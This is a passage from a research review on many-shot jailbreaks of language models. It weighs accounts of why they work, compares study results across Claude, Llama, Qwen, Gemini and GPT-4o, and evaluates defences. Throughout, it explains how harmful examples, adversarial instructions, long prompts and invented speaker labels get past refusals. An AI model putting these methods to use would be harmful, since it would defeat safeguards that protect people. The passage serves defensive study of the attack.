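The study also varied what the examples contained. When two of eight examples were harmful and the other six benign, the success rate was about the same as with no examples: 39% against 38% for the smallest Qwen model, and 21% against 23% for the largest. The benign examples seem to have cancelled the harmful ones in both models. Drawing the harmful examples from eight categories instead of one raised the success rate by 13 points for the smallest Qwen model, 14 for the largest and 17 for Gemini. The attack on the 8B model succeeded 52% of the time when eight examples were spread over several turns of a conversation, compared with 58% when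 they were all in one turn.

The researchers grouped the 8B model's internal activations into clusters to check whether the two modes correspond to anything inside the model. Two clusters described the data better than one, three or four, by a standard measure that penalises complexity. But the activations came from prompts with different kinds of examples, so the clusters might only reflect those differences. The test also covered only one model size, so it can't show whether examples move a larger model between the modes more easily.

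### Flipped labels as a harmless comparison

Harmless tasks allow a cleaner test of whether larger models learn more from examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues' flipped-label experiment, which showed that some large models adopt an inverted rule, included versions of Google's PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google had trained all three on the same data in the same way, so they differed only in size. The sizes of the OpenAI models that inverted their answers most clearly aren't public, so the researchers had to assume that the more advanced models were larger.

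In one experiment, each model received 16 examples per label, with a gradually increasing share of wrong labels. The larger models started out more accurate, but their accuracy fell further as that share grew. They followed the wrong labels even though a larger model presumably has a firmer grasp of what "positive" and "negative" mean, and so has more prior knowledge to override.

A second experiment, by Jerry Wei and colleagues, bears more directly on exponents. They replaced the labels with meaningless words, so that a model could learn the task only from the examples, and varied the number of examples. In all three model families tested this way, extra examples improved the larger models more. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's two smaller sizes scored near chance with eight examples per label, while the largest scored well above it. This is the counterpart,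 on harmless tasks, of a larger exponent, although the researchers measured accuracy, which, like a success rate, can hide gradual changes in a model's probabilities.

The later test in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* compares a model's answers without examples to its answers after examples with correct or inverted labels. The researchers inverted labels by swapping "positive" and "negative" or, in a three-label task like RTE, by rotating the labels so that each took the place of the next. They tested only small models, so their results don't show whether large ones still follow inverted labels.

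Instruction tuning, as well as size, can improve learning from examples. With meaningless labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM at 8 billion parameters beat the ordinary PaLM of the same size by 9.6% and nearly matched the PaLM model almost eight times larger. If the same holds for harmful examples, instruction tuning could make a model more responsive to them without adding parameters. But this tuning made Flan-PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels.

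## Is it the examples or the length of the prompt that overrides safety training?

In Anil and colleagues' main experiments, each added example also made the prompt longer, so the rising success rates can't establish whether the examples or the length weakened the model's refusals. The cause affects how vulnerable we should expect larger models to be. If the examples weaken refusals, better in-context learning should make a model more vulnerable. If length weakens them, vulnerability should depend on how well safety training works in long prompts, which need not depend on model size.

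### Examples as a pattern to continue

Anil and colleagues propose the induction head as the mechanism that the attack may share with ordinary in-context learning. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Their toy model extends this idea from repeated tokens to repeated examples. Early layers condense each example into a signal at its last token, one attention head averages these signals, and later layers answer using only the final question and the average. If every example shows an assistant complying, the average settles on something like "comply" as examples accumulate.

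The toy model also has a second source of the power law. A head's attention to all tokens always adds up to one, and some of that attention goes to a marker at the start of the prompt. If the marker gets as much attention as one example, its share is a half with one example, a tenth with nine and a hundredth with 99. The content of the examples determines where the average ends up, but the marker loses influence as text is added, whatever that text contains. If real models have heads that carry a developer's instructions in the same way, any long text could weaken those instructions.

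Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models contain either mechanism, leaving that to later work. The studies that inspired their three stages used about ten examples or fewer, so applying them to hundreds is an extrapolation. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery still described the mechanisms behind in-context learning as an area of active research.

### Examples as evidence

A different explanation leaves the circuits aside and treats the examples as evidence about which kind of text the model is reading. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same kind of mixture as Wei and colleagues' model of the In-Context Attack, with an ill-behaved part P₋ that starts with weight α and a well-behaved part P₊. After a prompt made of the pieces x₁ to xₙ, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part are

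odds = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(x₁…xₙ) / P₊(x₁…xₙ)]

ln odds = ln[α / (1 − α)] + Σ ln[P₋(xᵢ | earlier text) / P₊(xᵢ | earlier text)]

Each piece of text therefore adds a term to the starting value. A harmful answer is more likely under P₋, so its term is positive. A paragraph on gardening is about equally likely under both parts, so it adds almost nothing, however long it is.

From this, Wolf and colleagues prove that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the model gives some probability. The proof requires α to be above zero, which is a mild assumption. It also requires the two parts to remain distinguishable, meaning that the next sentence drawn from P₋ must favour P₋ by more than some fixed amount β on average, however much text came before it. The sum then grows at least as fast as βn and eventually outweighs any starting value. In Wei and colleagues' formula, λ corresponds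 to α and Δ to β.

The second condition could fail. After fifty harmful exchanges, a well-behaved part of the model might assign a fifty-first just as high a probability as the ill-behaved part does, and still refuse when it has to answer. Further examples would then add almost nothing to the sum, which might never overcome a small enough α. Whether a model has such a part presumably depends on its training. In early tests on Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues saw signs that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour more distinguishable, which would give each harmful sentence more effect even as α falls, but they left this for later study.

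Real models seem to accumulate evidence more slowly than a constant β per sentence would imply. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model the evidence from N examples as growing in proportion to N^(1−a), so each new example counts for less than the one before. In a hypothetical case, a behaviour starts at odds of one to a thousand, which is a log-odds of −6.9, and the first example adds 1 to the log-odds. If every example counted equally, seven would bring the odds to about even. If the evidence grew as the square root of N, it would take about 48.

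Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with yes/no questions about five personas, including the psychopathy and narcissism sets from the original many-shot work. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. In the formula, steering changes the starting odds and examples add evidence, so the two effects sum. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. However, the researchers chose datasets that the model learns within 128 examples, so the fit may be worse for behaviours that it learns slowly.

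Their data also suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. The persona's answer is "yes" for half of the questions in each set and "no" for the other half. Length alone might weaken a model's trained character, but it gives no information about which answer a psychopath would choose. A model that goes from rarely giving the persona's answer to nearly always giving it must be using the content of the examples.

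Arora and colleagues use a Bayesian formula that also has separate terms for a model's starting belief and for how efficiently it learns from examples. They tested it on small GPT-2 models and then on instruction-tuned ones, where it again predicted when suppressed behaviour would return.

### Examples as training steps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that reading N harmful examples has much the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them. They first placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token. To visualize these activations, they projected them onto two axes fitted beforehand to ordinary harmful and benign prompts.

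With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts, which the model refuses. With 2, 4 and 8 examples they moved steadily farther away, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the benign side. Both models showed this drift. The drift fits the idea that examples have a cumulative effect, but the researchers plotted it only for harmful examples. Without a comparison using equally long harmless text, it could come from length as easily as from content. The plots also don't show that the drift causes the model to comply.

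The theory has two steps, and they differ in strength. The first is a piece of algebra. Suppose that a layer with weight matrix W receives the input A when the model reads the request alone, and A + ΔA when examples come first. Then

W(A + ΔA) = (W + ΔW)A, where ΔW = (WΔA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

The examples affect that layer exactly as a small change to its weights would. But the same is true of any preceding text, even a poem, so this equivalence can't show that harmful examples in particular act like harmful training.

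The second step supplies that claim mostly by assumption. Chen and colleagues write the activations after N examples as those of a model that has taken a training step on the examples, with parameters θ − (η/N)Σ∇Lᵢ. Here Lᵢ is the model's error on the i-th harmful answer, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in parameter space that raises this error fastest, and η is the step size. They then keep only the first-order term of the expansion, which makes the shift in activations proportional to η. This approximation is accurate when η is small, but a change large enough to turn refusal into compliance may well not be small, so the approximation is least trustworthy where the attack succeeds.

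The approximation also evaluates every gradient at the original parameters. Real fine-tuning would update the parameters after each step, so the formula describes one averaged step rather than N successive ones. Because it divides by N, a hundred similar examples would shift the activations no further than one example would. To reproduce the observed drift, η would have to grow with the number of examples, which makes it harder to justify assuming that η is small. Chen and colleagues call the prompted and fine-tuned states "structurally isomorphic" at one point, but they conclude only that the drift can be interpreted as resembling fine-tuning under a first-order view.

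Their success rates mostly rise with the number of examples, though not in every model. Between 32 and 256 shots, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B went from 22.0% to 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also became more vulnerable but reached only 10.7% and 12.1%. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots and did no worse after that. (The paper's main results give the same 63.5% and 39.5% for 32 shots, so one of the two sets of figures seems to have the wrong label.)

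### The evidence for length

All these accounts predict that harmful examples matter more than the length they add to the prompt. Kim and colleagues concluded the opposite in May 2025, after testing Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 harmful requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o all refused when asked directly, and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

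To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, they built three sets of harmful examples that each filled all 128,000 tokens. One had 128 long examples, one had 512 of medium length and one had 2,048 short ones. In most of their experiments, the prompt also began with an adversarial instruction, written to undermine safety training. The table shows success rates at full length, along with the result for a neutral instruction.

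| Model | 512 examples, neutral instruction | 128 examples, adversarial | 512 examples, adversarial | 2,048 examples, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 92% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22% | 2% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 88% | 85% | 80% |

A sixteenfold difference in the number of examples affected success rates much less than the choice of model did. Varying the prompt's length while keeping the number of examples at 128 had a much larger effect. Against Qwen2.5 7B, prompts with 128 examples succeeded 2% of the time when the examples filled about 8,000 tokens, 4% at about 32,000 and 92% at 128,000. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 68%, 4% and 88%.

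But the longer prompts also contained more harmful text. A thousand-token answer gives a model far more to learn from than a hundred-token one, and Wolf and colleagues' result is stated in terms of sentences, not examples. The comparison therefore shows that the number of examples is a poor measure of the attack, but not that length would have the same effect without harmful content.

These results also don't show a consistent effect of model size. At full length, the largest Qwen model was the hardest of the three to jailbreak, while the largest Llama model was the only one of its three to be jailbroken. In Kim and colleagues' further tests on smaller models, the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5 1.5B levelled off at about 40% by around 32,000 tokens, so vulnerability in that family doesn't fall steadily with size. Llama 3.2 1B resisted harmful examples about as well as the other small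 Llama models. The Qwen models' order of vulnerability also changes with prompt length. With the adversarial instruction and a single example, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against Qwen2.5 14B, 21% against the 7B model and 5% against the 72B one.

### What unrelated text does

To test the effect of length more directly, Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, essays by Paul Graham, or Lorem Ipsum, which is meaningless placeholder text. The results below are for prompts of about 128,000 tokens, all with the adversarial instruction.

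| Model | Harmful examples (512) | Harmless examples (512) | Essays | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 71% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14% | 4% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 2% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 33% | 15% | 95% |

Unrelated text clearly can weaken refusals. The 70B Llama model answered 3% of the requests with the adversarial instruction alone, and 95% when Lorem Ipsum filled the prompt. We wouldn't expect that if jailbreaks depended only on the evidence that harmful examples provide. But the same results are also evidence against length being the main factor, because success varied widely with the text used at the same length, from 15% to 95% against this model and from 18% to 87% against Qwen2.5 7B. Harmful examples worked better than harmless ones in the two models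 they could jailbreak at this length.

Longer prompts didn't always help the attacker, either. With essays, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B rose to 91% at about 8,000 tokens and then fell to 15% at 128,000. Against the 8B model, it peaked at 44%, also at about 8,000 tokens, and ended at zero.

Another test fills the prompt with copies of a single example. Copies after the first few should add little evidence, because both parts of the mixture can predict the repetition. Against Qwen2.5 7B, full-length prompts of this kind succeeded 4% of the time with a harmful example and 8% with a harmless one, compared with 87% for varied harmful examples. Against Llama 3.1 70B, they succeeded 79% of the time with a harmful example and 85% with a harmless one. Length or repetition seems to be enough to overcome the larger model's refusals, while the Qwen model responds to what the examples contain.

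Gemini 1.5 Pro, the one commercial model in the study, behaved more like the Qwen model. With no added text, the attack succeeded around 15% of the time. Adding 512 varied harmful examples raised the rate to 31%, while adding 512 copies of one harmless example lowered it to 3%, and the longest essay prompts lowered it to less than 1%.

The topic of the examples mattered more than Kim and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it has limited influence, which is true for some models, but against Llama 3.2 3B, 256 examples on a single topic succeeded between 32% and 100% of the time, depending on the topic. These prompts were roughly 32,000 to 40,000 tokens long. At about 32,000 tokens, the three sets of mixed harmful examples succeeded no more than 6% of the time.

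### Why success fell before it rose

Adding more harmful examples didn't steadily raise the success rate. With the adversarial instruction, the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B was 3% without examples, 49% with two, zero with sixteen, 4% with 256 and 85% with 512. Kim and colleagues found this pattern of an early peak, a decline and a late rebound in several models, and took it as a sign that the attack exploits something besides in-context learning.

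The instruction probably explains much of the decline. The more aggressive of the two adversarial instructions, used alone, succeeded on 97% of requests against Qwen2.5 7B. Success fell to zero when 64 harmful examples followed the instruction, and returned to 97% with 512. The added text seems to have weakened the instruction long before there were enough examples to override safety training themselves. The neutral instruction produced no early peak. Success stayed at or below 10% in every model up to 256 examples, then rose sharply in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. That is compatible with a gradual change in probability that becomes visible only with many examples, as in the original experiments on Claude 2.0.

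Harmful examples may also make the model more likely to refuse. With one to 64 examples, harmless ones worked much better than harmful ones against Llama 3.1 70B. At sixteen examples, the attack success rate was 57% with harmless examples and zero with harmful ones. Above 64, harmful examples worked better. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on many-shot attacks, which may have taught it to treat a moderate number of harmful exchanges as a reason to refuse.

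Kim and colleagues found that the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B became more vulnerable as harmful examples accumulated, while harmless ones had little effect, as example-based accounts predict. The instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples than the untuned one, but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Training seems to have improved the model's response to harmful examples without removing a weakness to long prompts.

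Some of the irregularity may be noise. With 50 requests, each one changes the rate by two percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers report five runs with the examples in different random orders, yet many standard deviations are exactly zero, even at rates such as 14% or 36%. Five different selections of examples would be unlikely to give identical results. In the tests that repeated a single example, where the runs clearly did use different examples, the standard deviation reached 31 points. The exact peaks and dips at small numbers of examples may therefore depend on which examples came first. The full-length results are less sensitive to order in this way because those prompts contained the whole set.

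### Can both findings be right?

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Anil and colleagues relied mainly on the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. Kim and colleagues preferred the attack success rate, because likelihood doesn't track successful attacks and tends to improve with longer prompts anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the negative log-likelihood fell steadily as examples were added, meaning harmful answers became more likely, but the success rate stayed close to zero.

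The choice of measure can't explain everything, since Anil and colleagues' success rates on Claude 2.0 also rose with the number of examples. It also can't explain why results for the same model differ so much. Chen and colleagues jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on up to 63.5% of HarmBench requests, and the attack also worked on it in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests. But Kim and colleagues' attack almost never worked on it once the prompt held sixteen or more mixed harmful examples. Kim and colleagues excluded requests that models answered without any attack, which lowers their success rate. Speaker labels may matter too, because Ackerman and Panickssery found that the attack rarely worked on this model when the labels were unfamiliar.

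Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may matter. Theirs came mostly from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues used newly generated ones. Developers may have used the public data in safety training, so the models could have learned to resist those examples. The results from the single-topic sets give this some support, because Kim and colleagues wrote some of the answers in those sets with an uncensored model. At full length, and with the adversarial instruction used in most of the tests, these sets succeeded 32% to 72% of the time against Qwen2.5 14B, while the mixed public sets succeeded no more than 14% of the time. But the two kinds of set also differ in variety, so the origin of the answers may not be the cause.

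Anil and colleagues' tests of topic give the best evidence from Claude 2.0 that the content of the examples matters. On requests about deception, varied examples from other categories worked, but examples of discrimination alone did not. If length had been the main cause, both kinds of prompt should have worked. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* gives similar evidence, since the attack's success depended on how many of eight examples were harmful.

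A simple combination would accommodate most of these results. In the notation of the evidence account, it is

ln odds = b(L) + g(h)

where L is the length of the prompt and h is the amount of harmful demonstration in it. Length changes the starting odds b, perhaps by weakening whatever text or training keeps the model refusing, and the examples add the evidence g. Different models could then be sensitive to different terms. The formula is too simple for Llama 3.1 70B, in which harmful examples worked worse than harmless ones at moderate lengths and better at full length, so g would have to fall before it rises.

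### An experiment that would separate them

Nobody in this literature has varied the number of harmful examples and the length of the prompt independently under the conditions of the original attack. Such an experiment would use a neutral instruction and a grid of prompts. Along one axis, harmful examples would gradually replace neutral text while total length stayed fixed, and along the other, neutral text would lengthen the prompt while the harmful examples stayed the same. The examples would need to be of similar length, so that their number measures the amount of harmful text, and at the same distance from the final request, since their position could matter by itself.

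If length is the cause, success should rise along the second side and hardly change along the first. If examples are the cause, the reverse should happen, and neutral text might even weaken the attack by diluting the examples. A rise along both sides would support the combined formula. Recording activations at each point would also show whether the drift that Chen and colleagues observed requires harmful content.

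The experiment would need to measure both the likelihood of harmful answers and the share of requests that the model answers for each prompt, because one can change without the other, as happened with Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the grid with newly written and public examples would test whether familiarity with the examples protects a model. Repeating it on several sizes of one family, before and after safety training, would show whether larger models respond more strongly to the examples, to the length or to neither. Kim and colleagues' results can't settle this, because vulnerability at full length was lowest in the largest of their three main Qwen models and highest in the largest Llama model.

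## Can many-shot attacks be stopped without harming in-context learning?

Developers want a model to learn useful tasks from its prompt without also learning harmful behaviour from it. Anil and colleagues doubted that this would be easy, because they suspected that the same mechanism supports both kinds of learning. A shorter context window would be the surest defence, but it would also make the model less useful. In Anthropic's announcement, they wrote that they would prefer a solution that let users keep the benefits of long prompts.

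Even if many-shot attacks and in-context learning share a mechanism, stopping the attacks wouldn't necessarily harm in-context learning, because a model could recognise a pattern in its prompt without continuing it. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Google's PaLM. The tuned models learned better from meaningless labels but followed inverted ones less. To test whether this is possible with harmful requests, researchers have to measure both how much a defence weakens the attack and how much the defended model still gains from harmless examples. So far they have measured the first much more thoroughly.

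### What safety training changed in Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tracked how the many-shot power law changed as models went through ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the intercept, which made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but it did not lower the exponent, so adding examples still made those answers more likely at the same rate as before.

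They then trained models against the attack. The supervised training prompts contained one to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight combinations, but the target answer to the final question was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept had again risen and the exponent had hardly changed.

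Targeted reinforcement learning had the same result. The team trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replacing the usual harmful requests in its training prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. A second model scored the replies and penalised harmful ones. Using such attacks in up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, which would shift the negative log-likelihood even if the model's behaviour stayed much the same. Anil and colleagues checked this by adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls that sharpness, and found that it moved the intercept far less than the training had. K, the floor of the curve, didn't shift noticeably. They conclude that an effective defence must raise K or lower the exponent.

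The team found that after enough supervised training, examples of harmless answers no longer made further harmless answers more likely. Their explanation is that the model had already learned what such answers look like, so the examples had nothing to add, rather than that in-context learning was damaged. The test used the same kind of conversation as the training, so it can't show how well the model would learn an unfamiliar task.

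### When a delay is enough

In the announcement, Anil and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". A long enough delay would still protect a model with a limited context window, because the attacker would run out of room for more examples. Under the power law, the number of examples needed grows as C^(1/a), so a moderate rise in the intercept can add many more.

Suppose that an attack works with 205 examples and that the developer wants to push it beyond a million-token window. In the tests on Claude 2.0, the longest prompts held 205 examples and ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, so a window of that size would hold about 2,900. If K is zero and the exponent is 0.6, training would have to multiply the intercept by

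(2,900 / 205)^0.6 ≈ 4.9

With an exponent of 0.9, the factor would be about 11. So if larger models have larger exponents, they need a bigger rise in the intercept for the same protection. Developers also have to keep raising the intercept as context windows grow. At an exponent of 0.6, a window ten times longer requires an intercept about four times higher.

An attacker can also lower the intercept. Anil and colleagues combined the many-shot attack with another published jailbreak and found that harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. Such a combination could undo the delay gained through training, so they doubted that a defence affecting only the intercept would last.

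Meta's Llama models may be an example of such a delay. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, targeted mitigation effectively neutralised many-shot attacks even with 256 examples. Later tests by Kim and colleagues are compatible with that. Their attack with a neutral instruction rarely worked on Llama 3.1 70B with up to 256 examples but usually worked with 512. Prompt length may explain part of the jump, because long prompts without harmful examples also weakened this model.

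### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery disputed the claim that training does not change the exponent. They combined two defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The first was input sanitisation, in which the company hosting the model removes the special markers for user and assistant turns from any text a user submits, so an attacker has to invent other labels for the speakers. The second was adversarial training on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a refusal or, for the insults, a polite answer. Half of these attacks used the standard labels and half used invented ones. The rest were normal conversations and a few number-sequence tasks, included to preserve in-context learning.

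The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate. The prompts had 48 examples, except those for the third set of harmful requests, which had 28. The invented labels represent an attack on a sanitised system.

| Requests | Standard labels, before training | After | Invented labels, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same source as training | 44% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
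| Harmful, second source | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, third source | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 0% | 73% | 1% |

Sanitisation alone was enough for harmful requests but not for insults, while training worked on both. GPT-4 Turbo, the second judge, gave similar figures, though in one case it rated only 54% of the insult replies inappropriate, compared with Claude's 73%.

The likelihood measurements also improved. After training, the slope was slightly positive on three of the four datasets, so adding harmful examples made the harmful answer slightly less likely. On the fourth dataset, which contained harmful requests from the same source as the training data, the slope flattened but stayed negative.

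Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the Claude 2.0 results to the invented labels in their training data. Without these labels, they write, the trained model does not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of 8 to about 50 examples (65 for insults) and tested on no more than 48. Their flat slopes therefore come from prompts no longer than the longest ones in training, and they did not test whether the defence holds for longer attacks.

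On the one dataset with a negative slope, the researchers projected that jailbreaks would begin at roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts of 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could reach the projected point. The projection is rough because it extends a nearly flat line to five times the tested number of examples.

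### What the training cost

Ackerman and Panickssery tested in-context learning by giving the model up to 64 examples, each pairing a string of ones and zeros with a matching string of the words "odd" and "even". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model could learn the task only from the examples. It did so equally well before and after training. This is the most direct evidence that a developer can weaken the attack and keep useful learning, but the task resembles the number sequences that the researchers had put in the training data to preserve such learning. A model might keep that skill and still get worse at learning from other kinds of examples, such as labelled legal documents or samples of a writing style.

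On OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, the trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of those it should refuse. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within chance variation.

The one measurable drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where the two judges compared replies side by side and preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model gave fewer explanations and lists. When judged one at a time, its replies were about as appropriate as the original's. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied set of normal conversations would fix the problem.

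They also tried and abandoned two methods that added vectors to the model's activations to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. In every variant, the vector was either too weak to stop the attack or so disruptive that it also interfered with normal processing of the prompt. We would expect this result if Anil and colleagues are right to worry, but a badly chosen vector could also produce it.

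The other method also trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the attack when they appeared under invented labels. This greatly flattened the slopes, and the model still did well on tests of other abilities. But the researchers considered the method too dangerous to pursue, because the model might be learning the harmful behaviour itself.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one kind of attacker who adapts to the defence, one who replaces the standard labels. Attackers who search for prompts that defeat the trained model might do better. If the model is open, an attacker can also undo the training by fine-tuning it again, as the researchers acknowledge.

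### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A developer can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tried two versions of this on Claude 2.0. In one, they put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the attack, following Wei and colleagues' In-Context Defense. In the other, they put a warning before the attack and a short reminder after it, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse.

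With 205 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warning. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. (The main text gives these figures for the deception category, while an appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended attack had succeeded on 73% of deception requests at this length, and on an average of 59% across the four categories.)

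The refusals may have failed because the attack's examples outnumbered them ten to one. Anil and colleagues note that a developer could add more refusals, but they consider it impractical to lengthen the defence to match each attack. They left the warning's effect on useful answers for later work. Because the warning tells the model to be suspicious, it could also lead the model to refuse harmless requests.

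The position of the added text may matter more than whether it is a warning or a refusal. The refusals came only before the attack, while part of the warning came after it. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues tested position directly by adding a single example, in which someone asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses, to a 32-example attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests. The success rate was 58.0% with the example at the start of the attack, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final request.

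Their defence, SafeEnd, uses this last position. The table compares it with ten refusal examples added to the prompt and with MUSE, an existing method that fine-tunes the model on safety data. The figures are for 32 harmful examples on HarmBench. The researchers could not use MUSE on the two commercial models because it requires access to a model's parameters.

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | MUSE | SafeEnd |
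|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | – | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | – | 4.2% |

SafeEnd did not weaken as the number of harmful examples in the attack grew. With up to 256 examples, the attack succeeded at most about 4% of the time on the two open models, and at most 2.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

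Chen and colleagues derive the defence from their theory that harmful examples act like harmful fine-tuning. They argue that one refusal pushes the model's activations back towards the region where it refuses. But in models like Llama and Qwen, the activations at each token depend only on the text before it, so an example placed after the request can affect what the model writes next but not how it represented the request. The theory also adds up the effects of the examples regardless of their order, so it doesn't explain why moving one example changes the success rate from 58.0% to 4.2%. A simpler explanation is that the last text before the answer influences it especially strongly.

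SafeEnd had little effect on standard benchmarks. Llama's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, went from 78.1 to 77.8, and scores on two long-document tests fell by less than half a point. Wrongful refusals hardly changed on XSTest, which has harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On OKTest, a similar benchmark, they rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. With MUSE, Llama's wrongful refusal rates rose to 28.0% on XSTest and 17.0% on OKTest.

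None of these tests measures how much a model gains from added examples, which is where SafeEnd seems most likely to do harm. If a user supplies 200 labelled customer complaints and then a new one to label, the model will read an unrelated question and a refusal just before it answers. That might make no difference, or it might disrupt the pattern the user was trying to set.

The results also need independent replication. SafeEnd cut the success rate of two other attacks, which build up to a harmful request over a conversation, to exactly 0% in all 16 combinations of attack, model and benchmark. One of these attacks had succeeded 100% of the time against undefended GPT-4o on AdvBench. An automated classifier judged the replies, and the researchers leave broader human evaluation and tests against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. The missing adaptive tests are a serious gap,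 because the safety example is fixed and published, so an attacker can prepare for it.

### Results on deployed models

Before announcing the attack in April 2024, Anthropic briefed other developers and put defences in place. Anil and colleagues reported in the announcement that classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model worked better than fine-tuning. A test of a commercial service may therefore measure separate filters as well as the model's own training.

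Chen and colleagues' many-shot attacks succeeded about 10% of the time against undefended GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, far less often than against the two small open models. But the prompts for GPT-4o averaged only about 2,600 tokens, or 2% of its context window. Longer attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also had limited success. On the same HarmBench requests, one of the conversational attacks succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-4o and 57% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the low many-shot rates don't reflect a general resistance to jailbreaks. One possible reason for the low rates is that developers had prepared for many-shot attacks after Anthropic publicised them.

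Examples can still influence newer models when an attacker combines them with another method, such as the altered images used in the multimodal tests on GPT-5.4.

Outside researchers can't easily tell which part of the power law a company has changed. A 10% success rate could mean that adding examples no longer has much effect, or that the harmful answer starts out so unlikely that the attack needs thousands of examples. Telling these apart requires the probabilities that the model assigns to harmful answers, which Chen and colleagues couldn't get for the commercial models. The developers could measure these probabilities and publish the intercepts and exponents.

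### The 2024 prediction about size

Anil and colleagues predicted that the attack would work better on larger models unless developers fixed the vulnerability, but nobody has properly tested this. The prediction is hard to refute because when a large model resists the attack, its developer may have fixed the vulnerability.

Chen and colleagues' attack worked much better on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are presumably much larger. Taken alone, this result contradicts the prediction that larger models are more vulnerable. But the models come from different developers, and the commercial ones may have had specific protection against this attack, in which case the prediction doesn't apply to them.

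Comparisons within a model family avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. Meta had trained the Llama models against the attack, so Kim and colleagues' Llama results don't show what happens without that training. The multimodal tests on Qwen models used too few examples to rule out a reversal in longer prompts.

The researchers who trained models against many-shot attacks used small ones. If larger models cope better with invented labels, as Ackerman and Panickssery suspect, their developers would have to rely less on sanitisation and more on training. Anil and colleagues found the highest exponents in their largest models but ran their targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller one. It is still unknown whether training can lower the exponent in the largest models, and how much that would harm in-context learning.

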